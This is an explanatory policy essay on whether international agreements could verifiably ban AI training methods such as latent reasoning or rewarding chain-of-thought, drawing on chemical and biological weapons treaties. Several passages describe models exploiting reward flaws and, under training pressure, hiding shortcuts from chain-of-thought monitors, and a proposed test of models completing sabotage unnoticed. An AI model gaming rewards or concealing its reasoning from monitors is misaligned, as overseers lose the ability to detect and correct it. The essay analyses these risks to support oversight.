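# Can international agreements verifiably ban specific AI training methods?

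## What a training method is and what verifying a ban involves

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) choose a structure for a model, supply data, and run an automated process that adjusts the numbers inside the structure until its output improves. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line, as programmers do with ordinary software. A training method consists of the developer's choices about this process: the model's structure (its architecture), the data, the objective, and any reward for good output. Most proposals for an international AI treaty would limit the computing power used to train a model or what the finished model can do, rather than the training method. A treaty could also ban a particular method, whatever the resulting model can do.

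One reason to want such a rule is to preserve oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, warned that some changes in training could take away a rare chance to read how a model reaches its decisions. Its advice was addressed to developers, who are free to ignore it. A treaty would bind states, but they are unlikely to accept the restraint unless each can check that the others are complying. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons provide half a century of experience, good and bad, with that problem.

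### How developers make a language model

A company might want a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to answer questions such as "If a train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes, when does it arrive?"

A language model's engineers begin with its architecture, the plan of the calculations that turn an input into an output. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The model then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation to get the next token. The layers' calculations depend on the weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The engineers start with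 random weights, so the untrained model produces gibberish.

A treaty could already intervene at this point by forbidding architectures that allow latent reasoning, or neuralese, in which a model feeds internal numbers back into the calculation in place of text. Researchers have already built such models. In a transformer, as Korbak and colleagues explain, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model has written, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through text somewhere.

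Pre-training comes next, on a huge body of text. The software takes a passage, computes the model's probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually follows. The measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: about 4.6 if the model gave it 1 per cent, about 0.7 if it gave it 50 per cent. Calculus then yields the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The software moves every weight a small step downhill:

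new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Training consists of a very large number of weight updates. A treaty could restrict the data used for these updates, for example by banning training on laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) mention in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that an agreement might contain rules on types of training data and on training algorithms, as well as limits on computing.

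The pre-trained model can continue any text, but it may well answer the question about the train with a list of further questions about trains. Fine-tuning corrects this by applying the same weight update to a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers that people have written. A treaty could forbid some kinds of example here too, for instance worked demonstrations of cyberattacks. Because fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than pre-training, a cap on computing power would hardly restrict it.

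In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of copying an example. The model writes, say, eight attempts at the train question, and a small program checks the final answer of each. An attempt that ends in 16:15 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. In a common version of the technique, the weight update then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable, in proportion to the difference. Over many questions, the ways of writing that tend to precede right answers become more common, including some that nobody intended. In a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which outputs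 people would rate highly.

Working in steps can help a model earn more reward. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, such as "14:40 plus an hour is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:15". Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit flaws in their reward, or manipulate data to get a result, often state their intention in this text, where automated monitors can detect it. As long as the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good. But developers can also grade the reasoning itself, for instance for brevity, valid steps or inoffensive language, and the text may then reflect less faithfully how the model reached its decision. Korbak and colleagues also think it plausible that such grading would make models reason more safely, and they leave open which effect matters more.

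The practice that a treaty would forbid can depend on a single line of code, which determines whether the grading program receives the whole output or only the part after the reasoning.

Once training ends, the company freezes the weights and runs the model for its users, which is called inference. A rule about inference, such as a duty to keep records of the chain of thought, governs how the model is used, not how it is trained. Inference still matters for verifying a ban on a training method, because the same chips do both jobs and reinforcement learning includes a great deal of inference. The model has to write its attempts before anything can grade them. An inspector who finds a hall of chips generating text therefore cannot conclude that no training is going on.

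AI systems increasingly write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. A treaty could forbid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human direction. Such a rule would apply to how research is organised more than to any one stage of training.

### Method bans, capability bans and compute limits

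A method ban prohibits a way of training. One example would be "No party shall train a model that carries its reasoning from step to step in internal numbers instead of text." This ban would apply to weak and powerful models alike.

A capability ban prohibits models that can do certain things, however they were trained. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban of this type, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Neither the statement nor this definition mentions architecture, data or reward.

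Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, also propose a compute limit, which is a cap on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Their draft agreement would prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights would reach the upper threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens. By the estimates they cite, training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, already took four to five times as many operations as the draft would permit.

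Compute limits, capability bans and method bans require different evidence. To check a compute limit, a verifier needs to know how many chips ran and for how long. To check a capability ban, the verifier tests a finished model. To check a method ban, the verifier needs to know what the chips were computing, because two runs can use the same chips for the same time and consume the same amount of electricity even though only one uses the banned method.

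In practice, these kinds of rule overlap. Scher and colleagues would limit compute and also restrict research into better algorithms, because such algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. They expect to verify the research restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers. So even a proposal centred on computing power requires verifiers to learn how people train their models.

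### The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect on 29 April 1997. Its parties may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they possess. A permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), implements the treaty for its 193 member states. Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. States declare their work with the chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by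 the end of August 2025, as well as 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons themselves.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older than the CWC and provides for much less verification. It took effect on 26 March 1975 and has 189 states parties, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, a test (the general purpose criterion) that the CWC shares. The treaty provides for no routine inspections, and no international organisation implements it. It has a support unit with a staff of four, according to the unit's background paper for the same United Nations conference (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). Parties exchange yearly reports, called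 confidence-building measures, which nobody has a mandate to check. A party that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. A working group is negotiating recommendations for strengthening the treaty, including on compliance and verification. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix reported in September that the group had five negotiating days left to finish them.

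### From definition to response

Verification is the series of steps by which parties judge whether others comply. Suppose states agree to ban any reward that depends on a model's chain of thought. Their drafters must define the banned act precisely enough for a company to tell in advance whether a planned training run is lawful. States then declare where their large data centres are and what training takes place there. Monitors look for anything left out, using satellite images, electricity use, customs records or the testimony of insiders. Inspectors visit sites, read code and logs, and talk to staff. Someone must then judge the evidence, since a strange log entry may be due to a violation, a bug or a permitted experiment. The response can then range from a private query to sanctions.

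A chain of this kind can fail even when most of its links hold. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that Syria had declared, but it was never able to verify that the declaration was complete. It also documented numerous chemical attacks after Syria had joined, some of which it traced to the Syrian armed forces. The response to violations, a later link, can fail too. A working paper from Deep Cuts, an arms control project, calls it probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

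Verification can miss a violation. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) but secretly developed biological weapons, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that defectors, not the treaty's own procedures, exposed the programme. Verification can also go wrong through a false accusation. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of claims that it held chemical and biological weapons, but American survey teams later searched the country and found no such stockpiles.

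For AI, false accusations could easily be more common than missed violations. Suppose companies declare 1,000 training runs in a year, and five of those runs break a method ban. A check that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful runs will flag four or five real violations and about fifty lawful runs, so only one flag in twelve is right. If every flag led inspectors to examine a company's source code, states would soon tire of the treaty.

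Adding checks reduces missed violations but can increase false alarms. Wasil and colleagues review ten verification methods, from infrared imaging to chips that report their own use. They find none foolproof and recommend combining them so that one method covers the gaps of another. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations will together miss one in eight. But if each also flags 5 per cent of lawful runs, and a single flag is enough to raise suspicion, about 14 per cent of lawful runs will come under suspicion. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a government that knows all three checks can prepare against all of them.

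No treaty has perfect verification, so "verifiable" is a matter of degree. In its preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute assumed that total certainty is unobtainable and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. For a ban on a training method, the equivalent question is how large a secret run would have to be before it mattered. A ban that could be verified for the largest training runs, but not for a small experiment on a few dozen chips, might still be worth having if only the large runs are dangerous. The institute also warned that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all, which applies equally to AI.

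Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are early as well as reliable, which means they must appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The time to detect a violation plus the time to respond must therefore be shorter than the time the violator needs to benefit from it. The margin in AI may be narrow. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Proof found a year after a banned training run might deter the next violator, but it would not undo the gain. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy, and inspectors cannot watch every copy being deleted the way they can watch a stockpile of nerve agent burn, because they may not suspect that some copies exist.

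An international agreement can verifiably ban a training method if other states could discover a banned training run in time to act, without regularly making false accusations, and by means they would also accept on their own territory. Each method has to be assessed separately against these conditions.

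## Deciding whether to ban a method, a capability or an amount of computing

Computing power is easier to measure than methods or capabilities, and the most detailed treaty drafts rely on it. Those drafts also contain rules about methods, because a cap on computing does not stay effective for long by itself.

### How a compute limit would work

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first executive council, which other countries with influence over AI could join. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and bring them into monitored data centres. Outside those data centres, nobody could keep a cluster of more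 than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the upper threshold. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They think inspectors could enforce it because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them.

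If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar treaty text that adds a cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. Before starting a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a state would have to give the treaty's inspectorate all the training code and supervised access to the data. If the inspectorate neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead. The inspectorate could later request intermediate copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. The council could exempt uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology by a two-thirds vote, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

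These provisions already require more than counting operations, because inspectors would have to know whether a run was pre-training or post-training to apply the lower cap. While examining the code, they could also look for a banned method.

### Why a cap on computing leaks

Developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, and eventually consumer computers could train dangerous models. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer architecture alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump could come with little warning.

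The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of pre-training in language models released between 2012 and 2023. Some newer estimates are much higher. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has also moved to higher estimates. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each level of capability. The median line gave a 16-fold yearly saving and a weighted average gave 60-fold; the author expected about 20-fold for the following year. At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate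 of 3.2-fold, based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

How long a treaty's thresholds would last depends on which rate one assumes. A hundredfold reduction in training compute would bring a model like today's largest under the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cap. It would also bring a model that now needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP down to 10<sup>22</sup>, below which the draft requires no monitoring.

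| Estimate | Yearly saving | Time to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, from the 2024 study | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2-fold | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20-fold | 1.5 years |

The 16-chip allowance would also become less effective as a limit. Running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them would perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year and need five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. After a year of tenfold progress in training efficiency, the same chips could match today's 10<sup>24</sup>-FLOP model in about six months.

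Ho calls the evidence for all such rates "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely disclose how much computing they used, and hardly any public data exist on post-training. The causes of the efficiency gains are also uncertain. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's performance with 3 per cent of the computing. Since the draft agreement leaves existing models in use, a developer could use distillation to reproduce much of what a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP model can do while staying under the cap, and a restriction on algorithms alone would not cover this.

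Other evidence suggests that a cap might stay effective for longer than the table implies. In one set of experiments that Ho discusses, the transformer's advantage over an older architecture grew from 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the best algorithms help mainly at large scale, a limit on scale would also limit gains in efficiency. But these experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap.

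Even at the lowest of these rates, governments would need to supplement the cap with other measures within a few years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research and also have inspectors check that runs between the two thresholds use only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. This rule would restrict methods more broadly than a ban on latent reasoning, since it would exclude every technique not yet approved.

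### Why a capability ban comes late

A capability ban directly targets the models people fear, and more efficient training does not weaken it. A model that can help build a biological weapon would be illegal whether training it took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>22</sup>.

A ban on a capability is hard to enforce because someone has to train the model, at least in part, before anyone can test it, and a finished model is much harder to control than a training run. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, so someone could hide a copy on an ordinary hard drive.

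Testing intermediate copies of a model during training would help if dangerous abilities emerge gradually and the testers know what to look for. But a model that passes could still become dangerous if its owner fine-tunes it afterwards. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, which is hard to determine by testing the unmodified model.

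### Banning the method or testing the outcome

The same problem of timing came up in 2026, in an exchange about latent reasoning and about training that puts pressure on the chain of thought. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, started it in a post on *evhub's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that the main argument that current models are safe enough to use is that they could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, and that this argument depends heavily on monitors reading the chain of thought. He concluded that methods that make the text less informative are bad to the extent that they help a model avoid detection. Defenders of these methods reply that monitoring would not suffer. For example, researchers might learn to read latent reasoning directly, or a reward for good reasoning might encourage models to write more of it down.

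Hubinger argued that if the defenders are right, they should be able to demonstrate it. Companies should agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks unnoticed, even when testers do their best to draw the ability out. The monitor may use any technique for examining the model's internals that the company uses in practice. This rule forbids no method. A company whose model fails the test can improve its monitoring or undo the change in training that caused the problem.

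Mikita Balesni, one of the first two authors listed on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, appears to have written the main reply. Balesni found the proposal better than no commitment but preferred a rule on architecture, mainly because a company that rules out latent reasoning in advance has to argue about it only once, before it has spent the money. By the time testers examine a finished model, many people have worked hard on it and the company badly wants to use it, so every ambiguity in the test, such as how hard the testers should push, becomes a reason to let the model through. Retraining the model with a different architecture would be enormously expensive, so the company would be tempted to apply light fine-tuning and declare the problem fixed. This would happen again with each new model.

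Balesni also doubted that the test would measure enough. It covers kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for, whereas people who read chains of thought sometimes find things they did not expect.

Hubinger answered that a new technique is easier to remove from the next training run when there is clear evidence that it does harm. Balesni agreed that evidence would help but feared it would come too late. Latent reasoning might make little difference in the first model that uses it, but make hidden abilities grow faster from one generation to the next. By the time the trend was visible, the company might already depend on the architecture.

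Other participants disagreed about whether a method ban would cover the problem. One pointed out that as ordinary models grow, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down, which Hubinger's test would catch but a ban on particular methods would not. The same commenter thought the banned practices were too vague for binding rules. Another replied that this gradual change is hard to define, but said that architectures allowing unlimited hidden steps have a precise mathematical definition. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly already uses a technique of this family called recurrent depth (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026).

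Hubinger and Balesni were discussing commitments by companies. Balesni's point about timing is stronger for agreements between states, because a government would have to shelve a valuable national asset over a test whose fairness it could dispute. Foreign inspectors would also need access to unreleased models and the systems that monitor them. An architecture rule requires less, because inspectors need to know how a model works and can find out before it is finished. But such a rule may forbid designs that later prove harmless, and may fail to cover new designs that do the same damage.

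Balesni suggested adopting both rules, or requiring companies to publish test results without making the results a condition of use. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, worked out a version of the second idea in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Companies would report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, share their evidence on monitoring, and let outside experts check both. Because an architecture is easier to abandon early in its development, the reports would also cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The experts might not need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough.

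### The monitorability tax

A company may have good reasons to want latent reasoning. Delaney, Guest and Araujo's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up overall by keeping reasoning readable, compared with the benefit to society. The size of this tax determines what kind of rule is necessary.

If latent reasoning saved a company 3 per cent of its computing costs, most companies would probably still keep readable reasoning because engineers and customers find it useful, and a joint promise could bind the rest. If it saved 30 per cent, a company that broke the promise could undercut its competitors, so a national law would be needed to bind them all. If the saving were threefold, governments would worry that such a law would let foreign companies take the lead, so they would want a treaty.

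Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists considerations on both sides. A model that has to reason in text loses information, because text is a narrow channel. But models that feed internal numbers back into themselves are less efficient to train, because the chips can do less of the work in parallel. Delaney and colleagues informally asked some technical AI safety people how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI matches human abilities in general. The median answer was tenfold, but the answers varied hugely. One of the three researchers guessed that coordination would probably fail if the efficiency penalty for readable reasoning were above roughly threefold.

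A treaty is largely unnecessary unless the tax is high, but a high tax also increases the reward for cheating. If latent reasoning cut the computation needed for training tenfold, a secret run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could match an honest one of 10<sup>24</sup>, and inspectors would have to find much smaller violations. The collapse of such a treaty could also be dangerous, because companies would apply all the computing power they had accumulated to the newly permitted architectures at once, and capabilities might jump.

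### Evidence that a training method can do harm

The case for banning a method is stronger if the method demonstrably damages oversight. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) provides some evidence. It describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests that grade a program.

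Google analysed the run in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that point to shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

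Judging the model by its reasoning would have suggested a great improvement, even though its behaviour got somewhat worse. If the telltale features roughly indicate the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the beginning.

This run was small, was not designed as an experiment and did not feed into any Google product. In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. That is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can encourage those by itself. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so monitoring was less reliable but still useful.

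Anthropic has made this kind of mistake too, as Google has. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed chains of thought to a training signal in several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of training episodes for Opus 4.6. A treaty that banned the practice would therefore have to deal with honest accidents, and its inspectors would be looking for something that a company with full access to its own code had missed.

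### The precedent of the nuclear test ban

Some arms control treaties have long banned activities without limiting capabilities. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty did not limit the number or power of each party's warheads. It also allowed underground tests, largely because the parties could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Each side trusted its own instruments to detect tests in the other environments, so the treaty did not need inspectors.

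The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its main purposes, but it did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers kept testing underground and developing new warheads for more than 25 years. Testing is also not always necessary, since the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. A ban on latent reasoning would have similar limits. It could keep the reasoning of powerful models readable, but a government that wanted to prevent superintelligence would need a different rule, because developers could still pursue superintelligence with permitted methods.

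The drafters of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty could rely on physical evidence, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads debris that other countries can collect. AI drafters can't do the same with electricity use, since a banned training run draws the same electricity as a lawful one. They could still follow the 1963 approach of banning the part of an activity that others could detect and leaving the rest for later, for example by banning a method only in large training runs.

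### Criteria for a method worth banning

A method is a good candidate for a treaty ban if it is harmful, replaceable, definable and observable. Google's figures are fairly good evidence that penalising written reasoning is harmful. The case that latent reasoning is harmful is still based more on how the architecture works than on observed damage, and the harm may take several generations of models to appear.

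Developers can easily replace a penalty on reasoning by showing the grader only the final answer. Google cites its accident as a reason to exclude reasoning from such penalties. Whether developers can do without latent reasoning depends on the monitorability tax. A ban on latent reasoning will be hardest to sustain if that tax is high.

An architecture is easier to define than the amount of training pressure on a model's reasoning. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from Redwood Research, proposes a measure of how many steps a model can take without showing them. Redwood aimed the measure at worrying changes in architecture because its researchers found it harder to say how much reinforcement learning, and of what type, makes readable reasoning unreliable.

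A rule on architecture is also easier to check than a rule on penalising a model's reasoning. The finished model cannot run without its architecture, so inspectors with access to the model and its code can still find the evidence months later. A penalty on reasoning is applied only during training, so inspectors would need the training record to find it afterwards. In both cases they must first know that the training run took place, so a method ban would need much of the chip tracking that a compute limit requires. Barnett makes the same point more generally, that steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as stopping it.

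## Writing the prohibition: how the chemical schedules work and change

States that ban a training method will have to describe it in words that also cover the variations engineers invent later. CWC negotiators had the same problem with chemists, so they combined a general definition with lists of specific chemicals. Article II defines a chemical weapon broadly enough to include substances that nobody has made yet. The lists are in an annex, and they determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit.

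### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its chemical action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

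Chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, is on none of the lists, and states do not have to declare it. Chlorine in a bomb is still a chemical weapon, and OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped such bombs. The treaty's words about type and quantity help when a state conceals its intentions, because a few grams of sarin may be for testing gas masks but fifty tonnes have no peaceful explanation.

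According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Poisoning someone with a Novichok nerve agent had been a violation since the treaty took effect in 1997, although the treaty's members did not list the Novichok family until November 2019. People often mistake the lists for the ban, as in the British broadcaster ITV News' headline *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019).

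### What the three schedules decide

The schedules sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. States have developed some of these as weapons, and others pose a high risk for another reason, such as having a structure closely related to a listed agent's. The schedule includes sarin and two natural toxins, one of which is ricin (OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*).

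Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor (an ingredient) of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may make in bulk. One example is phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which factories now use to make plastics.

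These criteria are factors to weigh rather than a mechanical test, so states can argue about them. The quantity rules are much more exact. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Thresholds for the other schedules are higher where peaceful trade is larger.

| Category | Example | States declare a site above | Routine inspections begin above |
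|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams a year, for a research or medical laboratory | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Paracetamol | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

Some Schedule 2 chemicals have lower limits. Declarations start at one kilogram for BZ, a drug that causes delirium and that the United States once stockpiled as a weapon. Companies need to know the thresholds in advance because some declarations cover planned production. The UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), requires a declaration from any site that will make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year.

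The last row of the table covers nearly all carbon compounds with an identifiable structure. The limit falls to 30 tonnes if the compound contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, since many chemical weapons contain these elements. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. States declare ordinary factories because some could switch to making weapons. Multipurpose plants that work in batches cause the most concern because their owners can convert them more easily than plants dedicated to one product.

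### Substances rather than ways of making them

Article II of the CWC covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Sarin is equally deadly however it is made, and if the treaty banned only listed production methods, a chemist could evade it by finding a new one. The CWC comes closest to regulating a method in its rules for the one small facility where a state may make Schedule 1 chemicals for any permitted purpose. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the production line may not be set up to run continuously, although these limits mainly serve to keep output small.

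Unlike the CWC's schedules, a ban on an AI training method would target a process rather than a product, so the CWC is a poor precedent for the content of such a ban. But one of the CWC's declaration rules does depend on defining a process, and it shows how hard that can be.

States must declare plants that produce unlisted organic chemicals "by synthesis". When negotiators discussed chemical production in the late 1980s, they were thinking mainly of the processes that had produced nerve and blister agents, but industry was already making many other chemicals by fermentation or with enzymes. It was therefore unclear whether "synthesis" included biological processes, such as a brewery's production of alcohol.

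The member states decided in 1997 that production of scheduled chemicals includes biological processes. In 1998 they referred the same question about unlisted chemicals to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts. The board endorsed a broad reading of "synthesis" in 2012. One of its working groups concluded in the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014) that the term should include any process designed to form a chemical substance, although detailed exemptions might be justified, for example for producers of alcoholic drinks or biofuels.

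The OPCW then asked its members what difference this would make, and 32 replied. According to the OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017), 12 already declared plants whatever the process, though four made exceptions, such as for alcoholic drinks. Another 17 did not, for various reasons. One of them defined the relevant chemicals by two chapters of the international customs code. Adopting the broad reading everywhere would have added 2,904 sites that make food and drink. Excluding food, drink and biofuels would have left only about 60 additional sites.

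The broad definition with a few exemptions would thus have placed little burden on governments. Yet almost nineteen years after asking the board for advice, they were still following different rules, probably because each had already written its own interpretation into national law and no other state was offering it anything in return for changing.

The word "training" could cause a similar dispute. If a treaty defined it as adjusting weights by following the slope of a loss, it would leave out evolutionary methods, which change weights at random and keep the versions that work best. It would also leave out merging, which averages the weights of two finished models. "Any process designed to change a model's weights" would cover both, but it would also cover students fine-tuning small models on laptops. The chemical case suggests choosing the broad definition and negotiating exemptions before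 the treaty is signed, while states can still trade concessions.

### A purpose test without a list

The BWC has the same purpose test but no schedules. It covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", as a British paper to the OPCW noted in 2023, but it does not define them, list them or set thresholds.

This brevity has helped the BWC keep up with science. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) considers whether the treaty covers agents made or altered with synthetic genetic material. The treaty's wording on method of production strongly suggests that it does. Scientists first built poliovirus from chemically made DNA in 2002, 27 years after the BWC took effect, and states did not have to amend the treaty to cover it. But the treaty contains no list or set amount that a laboratory director could use to tell whether the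 work is lawful, or that a foreign government could use to support an accusation against the laboratory.

Neither treaty bans research by name. Both forbid states to develop weapons, and the CWC lists research among the permitted purposes. The line between research and development is a matter of judgement. In the late 1990s the CIA built a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs and tested it without live agent to learn how dangerous the original was. American officials disagreed about whether the BWC allowed this.

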